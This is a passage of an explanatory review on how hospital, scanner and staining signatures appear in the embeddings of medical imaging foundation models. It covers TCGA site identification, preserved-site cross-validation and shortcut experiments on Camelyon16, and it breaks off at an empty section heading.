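# Site, scanner and staining signatures in the embeddings of medical imaging foundation models

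## Where a hospital's signature comes from and how it enters an embedding

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of dyed tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides into very large digital files (whole-slide images), and much of the software that helps read them is built on foundation models. These are neural networks trained on huge collections of images, usually without diagnoses, that turn each new image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine such models for pathology, with embeddings of 384 to 2,048 numbers. To build a tumour detector, a developer can leave the foundation model, or encoder, unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Radiology has similar encoders for X-ray, CT and MRI.

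Developers want the embedding to describe the patient's tissue, but it also records how the laboratory made the image, often in enough detail to identify the hospital. Any pattern that allows this is a site signature. Site signatures commonly arise from batch effects, which *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction* (2026) defines as systematic variability from non-biological causes such as tissue processing, staining protocols and scanner settings. If one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases in the training data, a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital, and then fail on patients from other hospitals.

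### From the operating theatre to the pixel

Tissue starts to decay when it loses its blood supply. The laboratory stops this by fixation, usually in a formaldehyde solution that cross-links the proteins. The delay before fixation and the time in the solution both vary. El Moutaoukkil, Chbani and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology*, cut tumour and normal tissue from digestive organs into small cubes and varied the two times separately. Cells swelled when fixation was delayed by more than 24 hours, and nuclei smudged when it lasted too long. The study used four fragments per tissue type at each time point, so it supports the direction of these effects but provides little evidence of their size.

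The choice between formalin and freezing matters more. *Quantifying the effects of biopsy fixation and staining panel design* found that in kidney biopsies from lupus patients, the average T cell covered 55.5% less area in formalin-fixed samples than in frozen ones. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) cites an earlier model by Weng and colleagues that distinguished the two types from slide thumbnails alone, with an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

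A technician next embeds the tissue in paraffin wax and slices it. Each laboratory sets its own thickness, typically between 2 and 5 micrometres. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of thickness. A single technician cut 16 thyroid samples at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, and the team stained all the slides in one batch and scanned them on one machine. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier. The measured area of the nuclei also increased with thickness up to about 4 micrometres, probably because a thicker slice more often contains the widest part of a nucleus. A laboratory's choice of thickness can therefore change the measured size of nuclei, which pathologists interpret as a biological feature.

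Tissue slices are nearly transparent, so laboratories routinely stain them with haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours the rest of the cell pink (together, H&E). In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) measured dye uptake on a standard film stuck to glass slides, which removes the tissue as a source of variation. Uptake rose linearly with staining time. They then followed three staining machines of the same model, running the same protocol in one clinical laboratory. Over five days the film's absorbance varied by 23 to 30% within each machine (standard deviation as a share of the mean), against 6 to 9% within a single run, although the differences between days were statistically significant on only one machine. Staining of tissue drifts in a similar way. In an experiment by Gray and colleagues, reported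 in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, the ratio of the two dyes differed by 0.47% between slides stained on the same day and by 8.32% between days. A hospital's slides therefore span a range of hues, and two tiles from one slide will usually match more closely than tiles from two slides of the same hospital, which matters for the testing discussed below.

After staining, a technician glues a cover glass over the tissue, sometimes trapping air bubbles, and the slide goes into the scanner. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide for computer scientists, describes how the scanner affects the image. Two scanners advertised as 40× magnification can differ twofold in the width of tissue that one pixel covers. The lens limits sharpness, and resampling cannot undo that limit. Scanners that photograph a slide in squares can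 leave seams between the squares, and those that work line by line can leave bands. Scanners also affect colour. According to *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, the same slides in one public dataset look pink from an Aperio scanner and more purple from a Hamamatsu.

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent slices of 14 tumours, using one block per tumour, to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining, then scanned the returned slides on three machines. When they plotted the colours, the images grouped largely by scanner and much less by laboratory. They caution that they cannot quantify either contribution from the plot.

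A large slide scanned at 40× can exceed 10 gigabytes, so laboratories compress it, often with JPEG. Pathologists usually can't see the loss, but it changes the embedding. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compared the embeddings of original and compressed images from three pathology encoders. JPEG shifted the embeddings further than a learned compression method that needed half the storage.

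Software finally cuts the slide into tiles that the encoder can accept. Kömen and colleagues used squares of 256 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each tile shows tissue about an eighth of a millimetre wide. *HERO* (2026), an encoder, used squares of 784 pixels shrunk to 392, with 1.1 billion tiles from about 575,000 slides and three scanner platforms. Every tile carries the effects of its slide's fixation, thickness, stain, optics and compression. Laboratories seldom document all these settings, so researchers generally have only the hospital's name as a single label for all of them.

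Radiology doesn't cut or stain tissue, but the steps that produce its images can also leave a signature. In an X-ray, the tube voltage, the detector and the manufacturer's processing software set contrast and noise, and technicians may place lead letters in the picture to mark left and right. A CT scanner reconstructs its slices from many projections, and the radiation dose, the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel (a filter that trades sharpness against noise) determine the texture. CT brightness follows a calibrated scale, but ordinary MRI brightness has no such scale and depends on the magnet's field strength, the receiving coil and the timing of the pulses, so the same brain can yield quite different numbers on two machines. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) cites DeGrave and colleagues for the finding that models trained on radiographs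 tended to learn medically irrelevant cues, usually ones that came from how the data were acquired.

### Why pretraining keeps the signature

Most recent pathology encoders learn by self-supervision, meaning that the training signal comes from the images themselves and not from a pathologist's labels. The commonest recipe is DINO, and *StainNet* (2025), which uses it, describes the procedure. Two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher, look at crops of one image. The teacher receives large crops. The student receives those and small ones too. Each network outputs a list of probabilities over many categories that have no names, and training adjusts the student until its list matches the teacher's. For a teacher crop x and a student crop x′ the loss is the cross-entropy

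L = −Σₖ Pₜ(x)ₖ · log Pₛ(x′)ₖ,

where k runs over the categories. The teacher does not train on this loss. Its weights follow the student's as a slow moving average. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, rule out the trivial solution in which every image on earth gets the same list.

This loss favours features that have the same value in any two crops of one image but differ between images. Stain and scanner effects fit that description almost perfectly. Tissue fits it less well, because one crop may hold mostly tumour and the other mostly connective tissue, even though both went through the same dye bath and scanner. The objective therefore does not push the encoder to discard the signature and may well reward keeping it. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) summarises two relatives of DINO: iBOT, which adds a target for hidden patches of the image,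 and DINOv2, which combines DINO and iBOT. The same reasoning applies to both, because the hidden patches share their stain with the visible ones. Developers do recolour and blur crops at random, as *DaX* (2026) does, which makes crops of one image differ in whatever the distortions imitate, but not in section thickness.

This argument rests on the design of the loss, and the direct evidence for it is limited. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) make the general point that self-supervision captures any recurring structure, technical or biological. They also compared 20 pathology encoders with DINOv2-B, a model trained on natural images, using lymph-node tiles from the Camelyon collection. A simple classifier identified the hospital from DINOv2-B's embeddings with 91% balanced accuracy. All 20 pathology encoders scored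 higher, though one did so by a very small margin. The pathology encoders also scored higher at telling tumour from normal tissue, so pathology pretraining may help embeddings capture everything visible on a slide, including the hospital's signature. Either way, much of the signature is clear enough in the pixels for a network to pick up without pathology training.

### Reading the hospital out of an embedding

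That simple classifier is called a probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for tiles whose hospital is known, and fits a model so simple that any success must come from information in the embedding. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each hospital and picks the hospital with the highest sum, which draws flat boundaries through the embedding space. A k-NN probe has no weights. It finds the k nearest training tiles and picks the most common hospital among them. Kömen and colleagues used both, with k = 5, and an even simpler probe that assigns each tile to the hospital with the nearest average embedding. A linear probe can detect a faint pattern spread over hundreds of numbers, but a k-NN probe succeeds only if tiles from the same hospital lie close together.

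Training and test tiles must come from different patients. If slides had no hospital signature and differed only by a random hue per slide, a k-NN probe would still predict the right hospital nearly every time under a random split of tiles. It would find each test tile's neighbours among the other tiles of the same slide. Under a split by patient, its accuracy would fall to chance. Splitting by slide is not enough because two slides from one patient share that patient's biology and may share a wax block and a staining run. Kömen and colleagues split their data by patient, with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. Dehkharghanian and colleagues used the 619 patients with more than one slide for training only.

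Even with a clean split, it is unclear what a probe is detecting, because hospitals also treat different patients and the probe can use those differences as easily as differences in staining.

### Decodable, dominant, used

Papers on this subject often conflate decodability, dominance and use. Decodability means that a probe can recover the site from the embeddings. Dominance means that the site has more influence than biology on which embeddings lie close together. Use means that a diagnostic tool built on the embeddings bases its answers on the site. Evidence of decodability does not establish the other two. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found the hospital decodable at 91 to 100% for all 20 pathology encoders, but by their distance-based measure, biology dominated for the typical tile in 13 of them.

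An embedding of two numbers, m and s, shows how a hospital can be decodable without dominating. The number m describes the shape of the cells and is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The number s describes the stain and is +c for hospital A and −c for hospital B. The hospital can be decoded from the sign of s for any positive c. A tumour tile from A lies 2c away from a tumour tile from B and 2 away from a normal tile from A, so the hospital dominates when c exceeds 1.

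A linear tumour detector can be trained by least squares, with target +1 for tumour and −1 for normal. If each hospital supplies equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles, s is uncorrelated with the target, and the fit gives m a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0. The detector therefore does not use the site even at c = 3, where the site is decodable and dominates every distance.

Suppose instead that all tumours come from hospital A and all normal tissue from hospital B. In the training data, the site feature s then equals c times the tissue feature m, so many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the pair with the smallest norm, which is 1/(1 + c²) for m and c/(1 + c²) for s. When a tumour arrives from hospital B, the weight on s pulls the prediction towards normal.

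| | c = 0.5 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to same tissue, other hospital | 1 | 6 |
| Distance to other tissue, same hospital | 2 | 2 |
| Weights on m and s, balanced training | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Weights on m and s, all tumours from A | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Score of a tumour from B after that training | +0.6 (correct) | −0.8 (wrong) |

The encoder and the decodability are the same in both training runs. Only the correlation between site and label changed, which turned a harmless feature into a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data without any medical connection to it. In this example, the tool fails outright exactly when c is above 1, the threshold for dominance. Kömen and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for real encoders. They cite Hermann and colleagues, who found that networks rely on easily available features over more predictive ones; c is a crude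 stand-in for availability. When Kömen and colleagues completely confounded hospital and tumour in real slides, accuracy on the reversed combination fell below chance. Among the encoders Grisi and colleagues tested, those with more biology-dominated distances lost less accuracy to such a shortcut (rank correlation 0.88 on Camelyon, with test tiles from the training hospitals).

A classifier can rely on the hospital even when hospital and diagnosis are only partly correlated. In the example, m predicted the diagnosis perfectly, which real morphology seldom does. If m instead includes random noise with the same variance as the signal, and five-sixths of the tumours come from A and five-sixths of the normal tiles from B, least squares with plenty of data gives cell shape a weight of 0.36 and the hospital, coded as +1 or −1, a weight of 0.43, whatever the value of c. The average tumour from B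 then scores −0.07 and is classified as normal. With a quarter of that noise variance, the weights are 0.69 and 0.21, and the same tumour scores +0.48. A given imbalance between hospitals therefore affects tasks where the tissue is only weakly informative, such as predicting a mutation from an H&E slide, more than it affects telling tumour from normal tissue.

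## Identifying the contributing hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Much of the early evidence that a network can identify a slide's hospital came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection of tumour samples, clinical records and slides. Two American research institutes began the project in 2006, and it analysed over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*. Researchers adopted TCGA for both training and testing because its slides are public and come with genetic and clinical data. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists several studies that trained and tested on TCGA without checking all their results on outside data. TCGA is still a common test set. For example, *Information-driven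 Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) compared eight pathology foundation models on its kidney, prostate and rectal slides.

### How TCGA labels and handles its slides

More than 140 institutions contributed samples to The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each sample's identifier includes a two-character tissue-source-site code, which Dehkharghanian and colleagues explain represents both an institution and a cancer type. Code 02, for example, means glioblastoma (a brain cancer) from MD Anderson, whose other cancers have different codes. A network could therefore predict the code partly by recognising the organ. Howard and colleagues avoided this by working within one cancer type at a time. Dehkharghanian and colleagues merged each institution's codes, which reduced the problem but did not remove it, because about 57 of their 141 institutions supplied only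 one cancer type.

If one laboratory had scanned all the slides on one machine with fixed settings, the signature could not come from differences in scanning and would have to come from fixation, cutting, staining or the patients. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *The Cancer Genome Atlas* describes a central laboratory that received and processed TCGA samples from 2009 to 2015, and the batch table of the Genomic Data Commons, which distributes TCGA's data, lists that laboratory for all but two batches. But the contributing hospitals had already handled the tissue. In its *Site Questionnaire*, the laboratory asked each hospital how many minutes passed between surgery and freezing, and how it froze and stored the samples. In its *Tissue Source Site (TSS) Shipment Checklist*, the laboratory told the hospitals to stain a slide from each frozen sample themselves and to prepare digital images "if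 applicable".

Accounts differ on how TCGA slides were scanned. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a centralised digitisation programme, and *GICPIdb* lists one scanner model and one resolution. But *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that its researchers did not know which scanners TCGA had used and that the highest available magnification varied from 20× to 40×, which is hard to reconcile with one resolution for every slide. Howard and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues in which JPEG quality strongly confounded classification on TCGA, so compression must have varied too. Scanner and file settings may therefore be part of the signature, and TCGA results alone are not enough to attribute it to staining.

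### How well a network recognised the site

Howard and colleagues studied over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer: breast, colorectal, head and neck, clear cell kidney, lung adenocarcinoma and lung squamous cell. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide, partly to keep ink marks from affecting the results, and the team cut the outlined area into tiles about 0.3 millimetres wide. They used Xception, a convolutional network (an older design that passes small learned filters over the image) pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained it to predict the site, which is more direct than fitting a probe to frozen embeddings.

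For each cancer, the team trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third, rotating so that each third was tested once. They scored each site against all the others, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 in squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 in kidney cancer. Hospitals treat different patients, so the team also trained a small network to predict the site from clinical characteristics alone. Its AUROC averaged 0.623, and in squamous cell lung cancer it was only 0.511. Recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the accuracy, although tumours can also differ in unrecorded ways.

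A simulation suggested that staining differences could reveal which hospital contributed a slide. The team took breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and treated 23 of the 69 patients as if they came from a separate site. When the team raised the hue, saturation and brightness of those patients' slides by at most 5%, a network identified them with an AUROC of 1.00. Making the simulated site biologically distinct, by filling it with tumours that lacked the oestrogen receptor, helped the network when the stain was unaltered but mattered much less once the colours had shifted. A digital tint is simpler than real staining, so the simulation shows only that a faint colour difference is enough to identify a group of slides.

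In the real slides, every colour and texture measure the team computed differed between sites, texture more than colour. The texture measures count how often particular shades of grey occur next to each other, so focus, compression and section thickness could all affect them, as could the tumour's own architecture.

### Labels that vary with the site

In TCGA, many of the labels that researchers try to predict vary with the site. Tumour stage differed between sites in all six cancers, and the share of patients whose disease had not progressed after three years differed in four. In breast cancer, receptor status, molecular subtype and TP53 mutations all varied, and only two of the compared sites contributed mostly patients whose disease had progressed within three years. Human papillomavirus status varied in head and neck cancer, and ALK gene fusions varied in both lung cancers.

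Standard cross-validation does not show whether a model relies on these differences. It divides the patients into equal groups, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out and repeats until each fold has been used for testing. Patients from the same hospital end up in every fold, so a model can learn that a certain stain accompanies a poor outcome, and that association also improves its test score.

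### Preserved-site cross-validation

Howard and colleagues' remedy, preserved-site cross-validation, puts all of a site's patients in the same fold. The difficulty is that whole sites are large and uneven blocks, so a careless assignment can leave a fold with almost no positive cases. The method therefore treats the assignment as an optimisation problem. Take six invented sites that submitted 90 patients, 30 of whom carry some mutation:

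| Site | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mutation | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Without it | 5 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

1. Count the patients at each site in each label category. Call the count n(s, f) for site s and category f.
2. Choose the number of folds, k, and compute the ideal content of a fold, which is the total in each category divided by k. With three folds, the ideal here is 10 patients with the mutation and 20 without.
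3. Let m(s, c) equal 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise. Each site must go into exactly one fold, so its values of m add up to 1.
4. Find the assignment that minimises the squared deviation from the ideal, summed over all folds and categories:

Error = Σ_c Σ_f [ Σ_s m(s, c) · n(s, f) − (1/k) Σ_s n(s, f) ]²

5. Train on all folds but one, test on the remaining fold, and rotate as usual.

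Pairing A with E, B with F and C with D gives folds of 31, 29 and 30 patients. The sizes are similar, but the fold with B and F contains only two patients with the mutation, and the error is 226. Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F gives every fold 10 patients with the mutation and 20 without, for an error of 0. Six sites allow only 729 assignments, so a computer could try them all. With 30 sites there are about 200 trillion, and Howard and colleagues used a commercial optimisation program.

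The same figures show how much a site signature can raise a model's score. A model that identified all six sites perfectly and predicted the mutation only from its frequency at each site would score an AUROC of about 0.78 under standard cross-validation, which many papers would report as promising. Under preserved-site cross-validation, its expected AUROC would be 0.5, because the training data would include no patients from the test sites.

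On the real data, the method balanced the folds as well as standard cross-validation did for 32 of 58 labels. For seven labels, at least one fold had a category whose patient count differed from the ideal by more than 10. All seven labels were for colorectal cancer, which had fewer contributing sites.

### How far accuracy fell

The team trained Xception to predict all 58 labels under both schemes. Keeping sites apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. The change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291, and the largest loss was for genetic ancestry in breast cancer. Of the 56 labels that the network could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 lost accuracy and 20 were no longer distinguishable from guessing. Some of the larger changes were:

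| Cancer | Label | AUROC, standard | AUROC, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | RHOA mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | ALK fusion | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Colorectal | RNF43 mutation | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Lung, squamous cell | Three-year progression-free survival | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Colorectal | Mucinous type | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy fell much less for labels that a pathologist can see under the microscope. It barely changed for distinguishing lobular from ductal breast cancer, or for grading kidney and head and neck tumours. Several mutations with a clearer effect on tissue also remained predictable, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. The earlier example with noisy tissue features showed the same pattern.

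The average fall reflects more than shortcuts. A model tested on an unfamiliar hospital may also do worse because it was not trained on that hospital's stain, even if it never used stain to predict the label. Howard and colleagues add that the method can hide a genuine link between tissue and label if the link exists at only one site. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance could have moved their scores considerably, which may be why several fell well below 0.5. The team also chose a one-sided test because their results showed almost no improvements, and this somewhat overstates the significance of individual results. Still, scores fell for 51 of 56 labels, too many to dismiss as noise even though many labels share the same slides.

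Howard and colleagues regard testing on outside data as the gold standard. They suggest preserved-site cross-validation as an easy early check when such data are missing, and ask researchers to report how each label varies between sites.

### Site information in features trained for something else

Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested whether hospitals could be identified from the output of a network that had never been trained to recognise them, which is closer to the situation of a foundation model. They used 8,579 formalin-fixed slides to compare two convolutional networks of identical design. DenseNet121 had been trained on everyday photographs. KimiaNet started from DenseNet121 and was then trained on TCGA slides to classify 30 cancer types. Each network turned a tile into 1,024 numbers, and the team trained a small classifier with two hidden layers to predict the institution from them.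 They repeated the experiment 30 times with different splits.

For slides from the 24 institutions that each contributed more than 1% of the total, the classifier identified the institution correctly 70% of the time with DenseNet features and 86% with KimiaNet features. For the other institutions, the figures were 53% and 75%. Accuracy varied widely among the large contributors. Slides from the supplier Indivumed, which have a distinctive purplish stain, were almost always identifiable even with DenseNet features, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. The F1 score accounts for both missed slides and false alarms. For Emory University, it was only 0.41 even with KimiaNet features.

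KimiaNet's advantage could come from recognising cancer types, since the cancer type narrows down the possible hospitals. The team tested this by repeating the comparison within each cancer type, where recognising the type can't help. KimiaNet still led in every type, by 14 percentage points on average.

Dehkharghanian and colleagues favour a different explanation, that KimiaNet learned to recognise hospitals because this helped it to classify cancers. Knowing the hospital seldom settles the diagnosis, but it rules out cancers that the hospital never submitted. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the hospital can be decoded from the embeddings, not that KimiaNet uses it to classify cancers. Training on any pathology slides might also have made the network more sensitive to stain and texture in general. Grisi and colleagues' comparison with a natural-image model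 gives some support to this simpler explanation, since pathology encoders mostly learn without cancer labels. Separating the two explanations would require retraining KimiaNet on slides in which every hospital contributed the same mix of cancers.

In another test, on squamous cell lung cancer, retraining only the last block of DenseNet raised accuracy in identifying the hospital from 65% to 76%. Retraining the whole network raised it to 78%. The earlier layers, trained on photographs, evidently captured most of the features needed for the task.

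The signature also affected image search, the task KimiaNet was designed for. A pathologist submits a slide, and the software returns the slides with the closest features, ideally cases that look alike under the microscope. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched only among slides with the same diagnosis and counted how many of the top five results came from the query's own hospital. Of 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 came from the University of Pittsburgh. Searches with those 10 returned 50 results, and 43 of them were also from Pittsburgh, compared with the 10 to 12 expected by chance. This suggests that, among prostate cancers, the hospital influenced the ranking more than finer differences between tumours did. Because every candidate had the same diagnosis, the results cannot be used to compare the hospital's influence with that of the diagnosis.

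### What later tests repeated

Both studies preceded most of the foundation models in use today, and their networks were smaller, convolutional and trained with labels. The central finding still held in the newer encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also cites PathoROB, a benchmark in which 20 foundation models remained sensitive to non-biological variation across 34 medical centres. The image-search result has only a partial counterpart, because Grisi and colleagues' distance measure compares the effect of the hospital with the difference between tumour and normal tissue, which is much larger than any difference between two prostate cancers. Howard and colleagues' figures for mutations and survival come from Xception alone, and the fall could be quite different for a classifier built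 on a current encoder.

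## Hospital shortcuts in a tumour test on nine pathology models

The networks in the two TCGA studies were pretrained on everyday photographs. Current encoders are trained on slides from many hospitals, often with the colours deliberately distorted, which might keep hospital differences out of their embeddings. Kömen and colleagues tested this on nine encoders, in what they describe as the first systematic study of the question. They checked whether the hospital could be decoded from the embeddings, then built a tumour detector that could use this information as a shortcut.

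### Recovering the hospital

The encoders were Ciga, HIPT, RetCCL, Kang-DINO, CTransPath, Phikon, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow. They have between 11 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Their pretraining data ranged from 400,000 tiles for Ciga to 1.5 million whole slides for Virchow.

The test images came from two public collections, TCGA and Camelyon16. The TCGA images were 210 slides of squamous cell lung cancer, one per patient, from five sites: the Mayo Clinic, the International Genomics Consortium, Indivumed, the Prince Charles Hospital and Asterand Bioscience. The Camelyon16 images were about 400 slides of lymph nodes from women with breast cancer, collected at two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and University Medical Center Utrecht. Each collection covers one organ and one disease, so a probe can't identify the hospital from the type of cancer.

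The team drew about 50,000 tiles per site, spread evenly across that site's slides, and trained the three probes described earlier, splitting the data by patient.

| Probe | Five TCGA sites (chance 20%) | Two Camelyon16 hospitals (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Over 90% for most encoders | Almost 100% |
| k-NN and nearest average | Over 75% for most encoders | Over 90% for most encoders |

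The nearest-average probe can only do well if a hospital's tiles, taken together, sit apart from the other hospitals' tiles.

In Camelyon16, similar shares of slides from Radboud (39%) and Utrecht (42%) contained metastases, but Utrecht's metastases were larger, averaging 993 tumour tiles per affected slide against Radboud's 508. Kömen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown biological differences may account for part of the signature. But the amount of tumour on a slide probably doesn't explain the near-perfect accuracy on single tiles, because most tiles at both hospitals show no tumour.

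Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, repeated the test on seven pathology encoders, most of them newer. Linear probes identified the Camelyon16 hospital with at least 99.8% accuracy for all seven. On skin cancer slides from Cologne and Munich, accuracy was 86 to 93%, even though the images were too coarse to show individual nuclei. The lowest result was 72%, for CONCH on three TCGA lung sites, where chance is 33%. The other six encoders scored at least 95% on those sites.

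### Tying the hospital to the diagnosis

For the shortcut experiment, Kömen and colleagues chose 28 Camelyon16 slides, seven with metastases and seven without from each hospital. They took 2,500 tiles from each slide, all tumour or all normal. They trained linear probes to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, using four training sets of 12 slides (30,000 tiles) each. Half the tiles in every set were tumour, and half came from each hospital. The sets differed only in how hospital and diagnosis were paired. The table shows slide counts, and its last column gives the score from labelling every Radboud tile tumour and every Utrecht tile normal, regardless of the tissue.

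| Share of tumour tiles, Radboud/Utrecht | Radboud normal | Radboud tumour | Utrecht normal | Utrecht tumour | Accuracy of the hospital-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 67/33 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 83/17 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 100/0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Test set for all four | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The test set reverses the association, with normal tiles from Radboud and tumour tiles from Utrecht. These combinations become rare in the training sets and are missing from the last one. The team trained each probe for 20 rounds and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation slides. Those slides had the same imbalance as the training set, so this step did not discourage the shortcut.

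After balanced training, the probes classified more than 90% of the test tiles correctly. Accuracy fell as the imbalance grew. After training on the 100/0 set, it was below the 50% expected from guessing, and below 20% with some encoders. Recolouring the tiles to a common stain first helped, but accuracy at 100/0 stayed below chance.

The fall below chance is important because a probe that had learned nothing would score only about 50% on the balanced test set. A probe that labelled every test tile normal because the tiles were unfamiliar would also score 50%. To score well below that, a probe must have learned a cue that predicts the wrong label in the test set. The hospital fits this description, because the experiment reversed its relation to the diagnosis and left the appearance of tumours unchanged. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) includes this kind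 of reversal in its definition of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue and fails when the cue is removed, reversed or transported.

In this test set, the hospital and the tissue always point to opposite answers. If a probe uses only those two cues, its accuracy is the share of tiles on which the tissue had more influence than the hospital. An accuracy of 30% would mean that the hospital had more influence on 70% of the tiles.

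### Other explanations for the fall

The test set contains only four slides, and tiles from one slide resemble each other, so 10,000 tiles provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tiles would. Kömen and colleagues repeated the training five times, but on the same slides, so the spread across runs doesn't show how much the results would vary with different slides. Probes trained on the balanced training set, which serves as a control, classified the same four slides well, so those slides were not simply hard to read.

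Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 56 Camelyon16 slides, eight of them in the test set, but reversed the hospitals' roles, so that all the tumours in their most biased training set came from Utrecht. The pathology encoders' AUROC fell almost to zero, meaning that nearly every normal tile in the test set received a higher tumour score than nearly every tumour tile. The result therefore does not depend on which hospital supplies the tumours or where the probe sets its threshold. On TCGA lung slides from three sites, the same encoders' AUROC also fell to 0.5 or lower under complete confounding.

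Zhang and colleagues' own method suggests that the test can be passed. A general-purpose language model that accepts images describes groups of similar tiles in words, under instructions to mention cells and tissue structure but not colour or brightness. A second model turns the descriptions into embeddings. A linear probe identified the Camelyon16 hospital from these embeddings only 62% of the time, and tumour detection stayed nearly perfect even in the fully confounded test. The comparison is not quite even, because the language model receives about 250 tiles from a slide at once and each tile's embedding mixes the descriptions of several groups. On the lung slides, the method also lost accuracy as the confounding increased, though less than the others did.

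In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained tumour detectors on one Camelyon16 hospital and tested them on the other. Because the training data came from only one hospital, the detectors could not use the hospital signature to predict the label. The seven pathology encoders reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 at the unfamiliar hospital, almost the same as when both hospitals were in the training data. On the lung slides, their AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07 at an unfamiliar site. An unfamiliar stain can therefore lower performance somewhat by itself, but it explains almost none of the collapse on Camelyon16.

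### Distances between tiles

A linear probe can ignore parts of an embedding, but methods that work directly with distances, such as image search and clustering, use all of it. To see how the hospital affects distances, Kömen and colleagues measured how far other tiles lay from one Camelyon16 tumour tile in the embeddings of CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and Virchow. They used 1,000 tiles from the same slide, 5,000 from five other slides at the same hospital and 5,000 from five slides at the other hospital. Every slide contained metastases and supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles.

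On the reference tile's own slide, tumour tiles were clearly closer to it than normal tiles were. Among tiles from other slides, the distances to tumour and normal tissue largely overlapped, and the closest tiles from the other hospital were farther away than the closest from the same hospital. A tumour tile from the other hospital was about as far away as a normal tile from the reference tile's own hospital. In the earlier example of a two-number embedding, this corresponds to c = 1, where the hospital starts to dominate.

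Tumour and normal distances overlapped even between slides from the same hospital, because patients, tumours and staining runs differ, so only the additional distance to the other hospital's tiles is a site effect. The experiment used a single reference tile, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Grisi and colleagues' later measurements on Camelyon were more favourable, with biology dominating for the typical tile in most encoders.

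De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten encoders in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* and traced cancer-type classification errors to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre.

### Where the signature sits in the embedding

An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and the hospital might affect only a few minor ones. Kömen and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They computed these directions, called principal components, for the five TCGA lung sites, kept between 1 and 50 of them, and tested whether a k-NN probe could identify the site from those alone.

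With UNI and Phikon, ten components gave almost the same accuracy as the full embeddings of 1,024 and 768 numbers. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30. Zhang and colleagues later found that a few components of newer encoders' embeddings were also enough to identify the site.

The team then examined the components one at a time. Many of those with the most variation separated the sites well, but so did some with less variation, and the pattern differed between encoders. Deleting one or two components would therefore leave much of the site signature, and deleting all the affected ones would probably remove information about the tissue too.

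These results help to explain why the tumour probes used differences between hospitals. Ordinary gradient descent changes a linear probe's weights fastest along directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. If hospital and tissue predict the label equally well, the probe will tend to learn from whichever varies more. However, all the slides in this analysis came from one type of lung cancer. In a collection with many organs, differences between organs would probably account for some of the largest components, and hospital differences would rank lower.

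### Partial imbalance

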